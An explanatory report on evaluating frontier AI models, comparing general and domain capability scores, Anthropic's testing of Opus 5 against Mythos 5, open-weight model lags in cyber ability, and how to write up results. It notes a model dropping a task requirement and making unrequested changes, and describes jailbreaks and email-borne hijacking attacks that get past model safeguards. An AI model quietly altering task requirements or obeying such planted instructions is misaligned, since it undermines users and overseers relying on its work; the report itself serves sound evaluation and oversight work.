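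The combined results suggest different conclusions.

| Structural test | Predictive test | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate factor | Lower error | The domain tests measure something distinct from general ability |
| No separate factor | Lower error | The domain score adds information, but the case for a distinct ability is weak |
| Separate factor | No improvement | The factor may be an accident of this sample, so repeat the test with more models |
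| No separate factor | No improvement | If the simulations show good detection rates, the domain score mostly repeats the general one for these models. Otherwise the result is inconclusive |

Small suites will often end up in the last row, without good detection rates. Even with 29 models and 428 questions, Sharma and colleagues could not reliably detect abilities that correlated at 0.9.

Step 7 is useful whatever the other results are, because it concerns individual models. If the general score predicts cyber scores with a mean squared error of 0.30, on a scale where their variance is 1, the typical error is the square root of 0.30, or about 0.55 standard deviations. A new model that scores 0.8 above its forecast is then about 1.5 typical errors above it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, roughly one model in seven would be at least that far from its forecast in either direction,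 so an evaluator who checks ten models should expect one or two such gaps by chance. A gap of 1.6, about three typical errors, would be much harder to dismiss as chance.

The evaluator should also calculate these gaps for each domain test, not only for the average across tests. A cyber average could hide a difference like the one between Opus 5's ability to find software flaws and its ability to exploit them.

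## Using general capability to decide which domain tests to run

Some domain tests are automated and take little effort, but others need weeks of work from scientists. A developer can avoid some of that work by arguing that a new model is no more capable than an earlier one that it tested and judged safe. Whether this argument holds depends on which capabilities the developer compares, because two models with equal general scores can differ widely in one risk domain.

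### Relative capability assessments

The Frontier Model Forum calls this comparison a relative capability assessment. A developer can use it to support a release by showing that the new model is less capable than one that was safe without safeguards. The developer can also show that the new model is about as capable as one that was safe with certain safeguards, and then give the new model similar safeguards.

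In the Forum's example, the developer checks whether the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model it has already judged safe enough to release. General tests such as GPQA have a supporting role, because they can reveal jumps in capability that specialised tests miss.

Developers rely more heavily on general scores when deciding which models to assess at all. They typically skip these assessments for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on general reasoning and real-world tasks. Some developers also exempt models trained with little computing power, unless the model is specialised, such as one trained mainly on biological sequences. Using general scores this way is reasonable for a model far behind the frontier, but much riskier when comparing two leading models.

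Running fewer domain tests can save a lot of time and money. The Forum says a comparison based mostly on automated benchmarks takes days, while testing whether a model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm can take a couple of weeks. Studies with human participants cost so much that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

According to the Forum, whether a small improvement calls for deeper testing depends on how close the model is to a threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real-world ability. A small gain might matter if the model is near a threshold, while even a large measurement error would not matter if the model is far from one.

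### "Similarly safe" models in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also gives developers a reason to compare models. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if doing so would reduce risks, except for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

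Companies must also have independent evaluators test their models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exceptions: the company can't find a qualified evaluator, or it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on whether it performs comparably to the other model on benchmarks.

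The choice of benchmarks therefore affects how much outsiders can check. If a company compared only general scores, a model with a sudden gain in cyber ability might qualify, and there might be no outside evaluator to notice the gain. Companies need cyber benchmarks to support a claim of similar cyber risk.

### What Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the general-use and restricted-access forms of one earlier model.

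An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Anthropic says it may omit these trials for models that don't push the capability frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Anthropic's formal biology tests of Opus 5 were all automated. It held no sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous help with biology, and none dedicated to chemical weapons.

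Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 much more thoroughly. Experts probed it for biological and chemical risks, and five three-person teams took part in a biological uplift trial. A chemical trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

General scores alone would not have justified the lighter testing of Opus 5, since a rule that exempted only models with lower general scores would have required full testing. The Opus 5 card's summary table has 14 general results that include a figure for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Opus 5 is ahead on nine and less than a point behind on four. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Opus 5 scored 26.0% and Fable 5 scored 17.4%. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3.

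The index scores are too imprecise to rank the two models. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 7 points. The real uncertainty may be larger, because Anthropic calculates each interval by refitting the index on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks, and these samples overlap heavily. If the index were a simple average, the standard deviation across such samples would be only about half the ordinary standard error.

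Safeguards also distort some general comparisons. On FrontierBench, a set of hard science and engineering tasks, Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Fable 5 scored 33.7% in Anthropic's own runs. But Fable 5's safety filters intervened in 26% of attempts and passed requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, while Opus 5's intervened in 4%, so the filters may explain some of the gap.

The next table compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on the index and on tests from three risk domains.

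| Area | Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anthropic's index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| Biology | Long virology tasks (out of 1) | 0.80 and 0.87 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Biology | Virology questions with images (out of 1) | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Cyber, finding flaws | OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 79.4% | 80% |
| Cyber, exploiting flaws | OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 4 | 13 |
| Cyber, exploiting flaws | ExploitBench, complete exploits | 99 | 132 |
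| Cyber, exploiting flaws | Firefox 147, complete exploits | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Cyber, whole operations | CyScenarioBench | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| AI research | Speeding up a piece of AI code | 449× | 431× |
| AI research | Writing a compiler | 80.9% | 85.3% |

### What the general score would have predicted

If we knew only that two models had the same general score, we would expect them to be equally capable in every domain. This was roughly right for AI research, where Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on three of Anthropic's six reported tasks and worse on the other three. These tasks can no longer show that a model is safe, because recent models beat the top human thresholds on most of them. Anthropic relied more on its staff's daily use of Opus 5, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers.

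In cyber, the prediction was right about finding flaws but not about exploiting them. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5's odds of producing a complete exploit were about seven times those of Opus 5. The 250 attempts may cover fewer separate skills than their number suggests, because Anthropic found that nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes on the same test used the same two flaws. But Opus 5 also trailed on the other exploit tests in the table, so those two flaws alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

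In findings that Anthropic reproduces, AISI used simulated networks and, by contrast, judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. This is compatible with the Firefox result because the simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need to write a difficult new exploit. A general capability score would have predicted AISI's result well but the Firefox result badly.

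Anthropic concluded that Opus 5's cyber ability was between Opus 4.8's and Mythos 5's. It gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5.

### The extra evidence in biology

Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 overall on the automated biology tests and slightly better on some, which was consistent with the general score. It also led on eight of nine life-science results that Anthropic lists under general capabilities. But Anthropic judged it less capable than Mythos 5 of helping to develop new weapons, because of evidence from outside the standard tests.

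In a small experiment, the models had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs, after dropping the requirement not to bind to the similar protein, and nothing in the other. Anthropic says it got stuck checking its own work.

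Three runs are weak evidence. If both models had the same chance p of delivering, the probability of one success for Mythos 5 and two failures for Opus 5 would be p(1 − p)², which is at most 15%. The result therefore favours Mythos 5, but chance could explain it.

Better instructions might also fix the problem. On a coding benchmark, Opus 5 lost marks at high effort settings by making changes the task did not require. A brief instruction to stay within the task restored its performance in most cases. If a similar instruction stopped the excessive checking in biology, the experiment would understate what a skilled user could get from Opus 5.

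The judgement matters because Mythos 5 was already close to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for help with new weapons. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold, but called this decision "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. The strongest single piece of evidence for crossing the threshold came from an exercise in which six teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one.

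Anthropic did not repeat this exercise with Opus 5, so it skipped the kind of test that had been most informative about the reference model. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that restrict frontier biology research, but gave Opus 5 the same biological protections as Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 were as capable as Mythos 5, the Forum's argument based on similar safeguards would not apply. The decision therefore depends heavily on the evidence that Opus 5 is weaker.

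The evidence is thinnest for chemistry. Opus 5 scored 61.6% on a general organic chemistry test and Mythos 5 scored 58.9%. These scores are weak evidence of how much either model could help with chemical weapons, but they don't support the claim that Opus 5 is the weaker model.

### Watching for acceleration in AI research

For AI research, Anthropic uses a general capability score differently. One of its thresholds is AI dramatically accelerating AI progress, to roughly two years' worth in one year. Anthropic watches for this by tracking how quickly its models' scores on a general capability index rise. The index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

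The calculation uses only models that advance Anthropic's own frontier, each at its best-scoring setting. Anthropic plots their scores over time, chooses a breakpoint, and fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

With so few models, the choice of breakpoint has a large effect. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months and the scores are 140, 144, 148, 152 and 162. The table shows separate linear fits for each side of the breakpoint, with the breakpoint model included in both.

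| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per release) | Later slope (points per release) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 4 | 5.8 | 1.45 |
| Third model | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Fourth model | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

All three ratios describe the same history: steady progress, then one jump.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the previous three models, and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

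Anthropic uses the ratio mainly to rule out the concern that AI is speeding up general progress. If progress has not sped up, AI is probably not having that effect. But a speedup would not show that AI is the cause, because more staff or computing power could have the same effect.

Progress had sped up, so Anthropic had to look for the cause. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said AI had given them little help. It also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have caused the progress that led to its own release. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. The interviews are the most direct evidence but the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic keeps the details of the research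 confidential.

The next frontier model, Mythos 5, scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic noted that both models were above the old trend line by a similar amount, and concluded that progress had jumped once and then returned to its earlier pace. Measuring the distance from the old line is sensible here because a slope ratio can stay high after a single jump. If the next model in the example above scored 166, progress would be back to four points per release, but the ratio with a breakpoint at the fourth model would still be 1.75.

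The data are too noisy to settle the question, though. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5's 2.4-point gain runs from about −3 to 8 points, which includes both no progress and a gain more than three times as large.

Opus 5 then had the highest point estimate, but Anthropic classed it as a non-frontier model and left it out of the slope calculation because its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. The exclusion is defensible, but a developer should decide in advance which models count as advancing the frontier. Otherwise it could leave out a model whose score would change the ratio.

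### Missed jumps and needless tests

A forecast of Opus 5's cyber ability from its general score would have erred on the side of caution by overestimating how well the model could exploit software flaws. Relying on the general score would have been dangerous if Anthropic had tested Opus 5 first and then built Mythos 5. Mythos 5's general score would have been 0.8 points lower, so a screen based on that score would have exempted it from further cyber tests, and Anthropic would have missed a large increase in the ability to exploit software flaws.

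Needless testing also uses up the time of a small number of experts and can delay useful models. If a new model really is weaker than one that Anthropic has already tested, another uplift trial will probably lead to the same safeguards.

Skipping a needed test is far worse than running an unneeded one. A test is worth running if the chance that it prevents a harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of the test. A $1 million test is therefore worth running if it has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, which is SB 53's threshold for catastrophic damage. The Frontier Model Forum similarly accepts that developers may test too many models, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an extra test.

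Skipping costly domain tests is reasonable under these conditions:

- **A well-tested reference model:** The developer has tested the earlier model directly in the same domain, and it was well short of the next threshold. Comparing each model only with its predecessor lets small gains add up. If every release may score two points higher than the last, the fifth could be ten points above the model that the developer tested.
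- **Cheap tests from the same domain:** The new model does no better than the reference on automated tests of each important skill. For cyber, this means separate results for finding and exploiting flaws.
- **Equal settings:** Both models have the same tools and budget, and neither has safeguards that lower its score.
- **No new route to the skill:** The developer has not trained the new model specifically for the domain or given it an important new ability. For example, the Forum says that a new type of input or output that could help with laboratory work may justify full testing, even in a model with below-frontier general scores.
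- **A limit set in advance:** The developer decides beforehand how large a gain will trigger full testing, and tests directly from time to time even if no model reaches that limit.

Anthropic did not depend on such a screen for its cyber testing of Opus 5, because it ran several demanding tests and gave AISI access. The biology decision met the conditions less well. The reference model was near the threshold, the automated tests did not show that Opus 5 was weaker, and the evidence that it was weaker came from three runs. Repeating the crop disease exercise with Opus 5, even with fewer teams, would have been a better use of expert time than most uplift trials on a model far from any threshold.

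## Comparing relative risk between models

A developer can run its new model and an earlier one on the same tests with the same settings, but governments and outside researchers comparing models from different companies often can't. They most often ask how far open-weight models are behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The gap matters for security because, as AISI points out, a developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw a closed model but permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights.

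### Published estimates

Two of the most recent estimates concern cyber capabilities. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) uses Epoch AI's cyber index to assess GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Where an evaluator named a matching closed model but didn't estimate the lag, the table uses the time between the two models' releases.

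| Published | Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Kind of score | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading models, 2023–2025 | General index | General | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 benchmarks in five domains | General | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading models, January–May 2026 | General index | General | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 15 benchmarks | General | 6 |
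| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | Cyber | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Cyber | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Cyber | Nearly 7 |
| July 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Cyber | 5 |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Cyber | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis scores | General | 3 |
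| December 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | Cyber | About 4 |

The cyber lag is shorter than the general lag in CAISI's results and longer in Epoch AI's, so the general lag doesn't reliably predict the cyber lag. Lags also vary between harmless subjects. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A long cyber lag therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers have treated dangerous skills differently.

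### Why the estimates differ

Evaluators measure the lag between open-weight and closed models in different ways. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January, its successor scores 160 in May, and an open-weight model scores 150 in June. CAISI and AISI count from the closed model that the open one matches, which gives a lag of five months. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counted from the last day on which no closed model was clearly better, which gives one month.

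Epoch AI repeated this calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged the results. The daily lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model, so measuring it on release day gives the smallest figure. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber when Z.ai released it in June, but about six months behind by mid-August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

Noisy data can shorten Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of resampled datasets. Suppose the closed model leads by six points. If the difference typically varies by three points between samples, the open model wins in about 2% of them and still counts as behind. If it varies by four points, the open model wins in about 7% and counts as level. When Epoch AI required the open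 model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The estimated lag of open-weight models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but this is weak evidence that they fell further behind. Epoch AI's October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and it averaged the lag across capability levels instead of across days.

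The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are included. The two models that CAISI matched with GLM-5.2, one overall and one in cyber, came out only two months apart. Companies release leading models only every month or two, so a small difference in score can move the match from one release to the next and change the lag by two months. Some comparisons leave out closed models that few people can use. Raschka's covers publicly available models, while AISI's latest uses Mythos 5, to which Anthropic restricts access. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the lag may be too short because leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

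Even one evaluator's estimates may not be comparable over time. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, and in July it estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. Part of this apparent progress by open-weight models may come from a change of tests. Between the two estimates, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, in which V4 Pro was weak, and added ExploitBench. On all seven software, science and maths tests in CAISI's July table, the two models are within 2.1 percentage points of each other.

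### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two suites

The choice of tests had a much larger effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about two months behind on DeepSeek's own tests but about eight months behind on CAISI's.

CAISI's own results show how both views could arise from accurately reported scores. The table divides CAISI's nine published tests into two groups and gives the average score for each.

| Tests | Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
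|---|---|---|
| Natural sciences and maths (five tests) | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| Cyber, software and abstract reasoning (four tests) | 62.0 | 49.0 |

An evaluator who used only the first group would rate V4 Pro about equal to Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's own tests did. On CAISI's full suite, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, so its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, so at least that figure was sound.

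CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, which makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's, although the suite could still give too much weight to some skills. In the chart CAISI uses to compare the two sets of tests, the second panel shows only tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The panel explains why the estimates disagree, but it is not a fair sample of the model's performance.

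Familiarity with public tests may also play a part. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 8–10 months behind on private tests but only 4–6 months behind on public ones. V4 Pro's weak results on CAISI's two non-public tests fit this pattern. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on the public CTF-Archive.

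*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a third suite, Artificial Analysis's index, and puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the frontier and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. CAISI puts V4 Pro eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six, so the two sources also differ on which model was closer to the frontier.

### Cyber tests that disagree

Even when a report separates cyber from other domains, how models compare depends on which cyber test is used. In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag puzzles but far behind it on ExploitBench.

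GPT-5.5 also beat Mythos Preview on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 finished two of ten runs and Mythos Preview finished three, a difference that could easily be chance. An open-weight model that matched GPT-5.5 on capture-the-flag puzzles would therefore seem to have reached the frontier of April 2026, even if it were far behind Mythos Preview at developing exploits.

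Benchmarks also give conflicting results for GLM-5.3. Z.ai reported that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world security problems, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). On that test alone, it would not lag behind those models. But it did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, and Lee and Barry's broader index puts it six to seven months behind. If Z.ai tested Fable 5 with its public filters on, the CyberGym result may also partly reflect those filters.

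AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it was behind the leading models.

Exploit tests are the better guide to models' relative risk when the target is well-maintained software, and cyber ranges are better when it is a small, weakly defended network.

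### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used both kinds of test. It appeared a week after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and shortly before the company planned to publish the weights. The table gives the main results. The leading models' ExploitBench average comes from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

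| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, completed runs | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's 32.2% is all partial credit. The model reached some of the milestones on the way to an exploit, but it never ran code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the last and most serious milestone. Since it had no full successes in 41 tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks is probably below about 7%. However, all 41 tasks concern one component of the Chrome browser, so the result may not hold for other software.

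Kimi K3's result on the range The Last Ones is more worrying. It completed the whole attack once, so AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when it already has initial access. Its single success is statistically hard to distinguish from GPT-5.5's two or Mythos Preview's three. But the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and its designers built in a path for the attacker.

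UK AISI and CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability, using a score calculated from ExploitBench alone. The score's confidence interval is therefore wider than the other models', but it covers only the uncertainty from having few tasks. It doesn't account for how Kimi K3 would have done on capture-the-flag puzzles, or how much including the range result would have changed the score.

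The measured gap between two models can also change when their scores come from different reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. Kimi K3 therefore leads GLM-5.2 by 8 percentage points within the joint assessment, but by nearly 11 if a reader takes GLM-5.2's score from the earlier report.

Kimi K3 is also the clearest case of real specialisation among these models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranks third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and beats Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published. But on ExploitBench it scored about 6 points below Opus 4.8 and 8 points below GPT-5.5. These gaps are larger than the difference between GLM-5.2's two scores, so a change in the test set-up probably doesn't explain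 them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain why a model is strong in general but weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber help, so a developer who distilled Claude would collect few examples of that skill. There is no direct evidence that this happened with Kimi K3.

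Filters may not hold back such copying for long, if they do at all. A month after Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, has a similar profile. The programmer Simon Willison reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra. But UK AISI found that K3.1 Pro could not complete the institute's hardest range, whereas Astra had solved Zero Energy, the hardest range at the time.

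### From capability to risk

A less capable model can be more dangerous if attackers can more easily get access to it or bypass its safeguards. CAISI measured closed models' exploit-development scores with system-level safeguards off. The next table shows what share of each closed model's score those safeguards would have to block for GLM-5.2 to be more useful to an attacker than that model.

| Closed model | ExploitBench score (%) | GLM-5.2's score (%) | Share that safeguards must block |
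|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 21.4 | 47% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 21.4 | 63% |

Safeguards don't have to be perfect to reverse the ranking, because they can interrupt a long task at many points. If a filter independently has a 1% chance of stopping the model at each message, the model has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 messages, CAISI's limit for an ExploitBench task. GLM-5.2 never refused such tasks.

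This calculation assumes that every point on the benchmark is equally useful to an attacker, which is unlikely. One complete exploit may be more useful than many partial ones. The ranking also depends on the attacker, because one who found a reliable jailbreak for a closed model, or had privileged access to it, would get the higher score.

CAISI's other safeguard results for GLM-5.2 were mixed. Public jailbreaks rarely got past its refusals of openly malicious cyber requests and often made its answers less detailed. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. Because the biology test did not measure accuracy, this result is evidence of weaker safeguards, not greater ability.

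GLM-5.2 also resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. These attacks hide instructions for an AI agent in an email or document. Resistance to them protects the model's users from other people but does nothing to stop a user who is the attacker, so it should not make up for a poor misuse result.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on the simulated network. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so an independent replication would be valuable.

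GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is another sign that the model's refusals depend on the kind of request. For open-weight models, every such figure is also a lower bound on misuse, because users with the weights can train the refusals away.

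Publishing a model's weights can therefore raise its risk without changing its capability. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to complete safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were released, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For misuse risk, an open-weight model's lag should be measured to the date its weights are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available through Moonshot AI in October, about four months after Mythos 5, but its weights followed in November, so the lag is about five months.

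The risk from open-weight models can grow even when their lag behind the frontier stays steady. UK AISI found that the gap had "broadly held" between July and December 2026 while the cyber ability of open-weight models rose considerably. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for six releases and at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This result is more useful to someone protecting a network than knowing that the model is six months behind.

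The size of the gap also affects whether restricting closed models is worthwhile. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that powerful cyber capabilities could no longer be kept from malicious users. But Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score was then more than twice that of GLM-5.2, so the restrictions were still keeping substantial capability from most attackers. The case for Uren's view is stronger now that an open-weight model matches Mythos 5 on some cyber ranges.

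Cheaper models let attackers try more often. AISI estimated that a full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help only if V4 Pro has some chance of succeeding, and on The Last Ones it made less progress than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

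Open access also helps defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the guardrails on leading US models had blocked its requests. A risk comparison that considers only attackers would overstate the harm from an open release and overlook that strict safeguards can hinder defenders.

### Steps for a fair comparison

1. Name the attacker, the target and the decision that the comparison will inform.
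2. Choose the tests before seeing any results. Cover each important skill separately and include some private tests.
3. Run every model on the same tests with the same budget, and with as few safeguards as the evaluator can arrange. If a model misses a test, compare all the models on the tests they share.
4. Report the difference in scores, with its uncertainty, beside the lag in months. State the matching rule, the closed models included and whether the lag runs to the announcement or to the release of the weights.
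5. Compare a domain lag with a general lag only if both cover the same models on the same date.
6. Test safeguards separately, in the form that the attacker would meet. For open-weight models, assume that a capable attacker can remove them.
7. Rank the models for each type of attacker, taking account of access and cost. A novice using public services and a well-funded team running its own copies may face different rankings.

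## Writing up the results

Readers can't tell which tests, settings and model versions lie behind each score unless the evaluator reports them. A good report gives the results for general ability and for each risk domain separately, and shows how those results relate.

### The layout of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is a useful example to follow. It has separate chapters for overall capabilities, cyber capabilities, agent security (how well the model resists hijacking) and safeguards. Each chapter opens with a box containing CAISI's overall judgement, the main results and the developer's claims. Charts follow, and appendices give the scores, test descriptions, settings and statistical method.

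The box makes disagreements easy to find. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability. CAISI puts its less favourable software-engineering result directly below this claim. In the other three chapters, CAISI uses the same space to note that Z.ai reported no results, so readers know there was no claim to check.

CAISI also presents the general and cyber results side by side without merging them. Its summary names an older US model that GLM-5.2 matches overall and another that it matches in cyber, with their release dates. Readers can compare the two findings quickly and look up the evidence in separate chapters.

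CAISI chose safeguard settings that suited each test, switching off the US models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests and leaving them on for the safeguard and agent security tests. However, it didn't include Mythos Preview, the strongest model on ExploitBench, in the safeguard tests, so readers can't compare that model's capabilities with its safeguards.

Some details are harder to follow, though most would be easy to fix.

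| Problem | Fix |
|---|---|
| CAISI doesn't say whether the overall score includes the cyber tests, though the number of benchmarks implies that it does | List the tests and weights behind each score |
| Some error bars show 95% intervals and others show standard errors | Use one kind throughout |
| CAISI mentions only in an appendix that its biology test ignores whether answers are accurate | State in the summary that the report has no test of biological weapons capability |
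| The caption of the exploit-refusal chart refers readers to the wrong chapter and appendix | Put the safeguard settings in the caption |
| The cover date is 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July | Add a dated list of revisions |

The cyber chapter also doesn't name an attacker, or a decision its findings should inform. CAISI doesn't control whether Z.ai releases a model, so it had no release threshold to apply. But network defenders would still want to know which attackers and targets the results apply to.

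### A procedure for the whole report

A developer's report has to support a decision as well as describe a model. These steps adapt CAISI's layout for that purpose.

1. Write a separate finding for general ability, each risk domain and the safeguards. Put these findings in the summary before any overall conclusion about risk.
2. Open each chapter with the same box: the finding, the main evidence, any competing claim, and the decision that followed.
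3. Leave the risk-domain tests out of the general score. If an established score already includes them, publish it both with and without them.
4. Connect the chapters with one table. For each domain, give the model's score, the score that its general ability would have predicted, and the earlier model that comes closest. Use the same model version and settings throughout.
5. Put the safeguard settings and budget in the caption of every chart, because people often share charts without the surrounding text.
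6. List every test in an appendix, including those with awkward results, and date any later corrections.

### What each domain result should include

| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
| Threat | The attacker, the harm, and the skill that the test measures |
| Tests | The number and type of tasks, the scoring rule, and whether the result counted towards a decision |
| Model version | The exact version, and how it differs from the released one |
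| Elicitation and budget | Tools, prompts, attempts, tokens or time, and the state of the safeguards |
| Baseline | The scores of human experts or an earlier model on the same form of the test |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval, the number of runs, and any doubts about the test itself |
| Decision rule | The result that would have changed the decision, and when the developer chose it |
| Withheld details | What is missing, why, and who outside the company has seen it |

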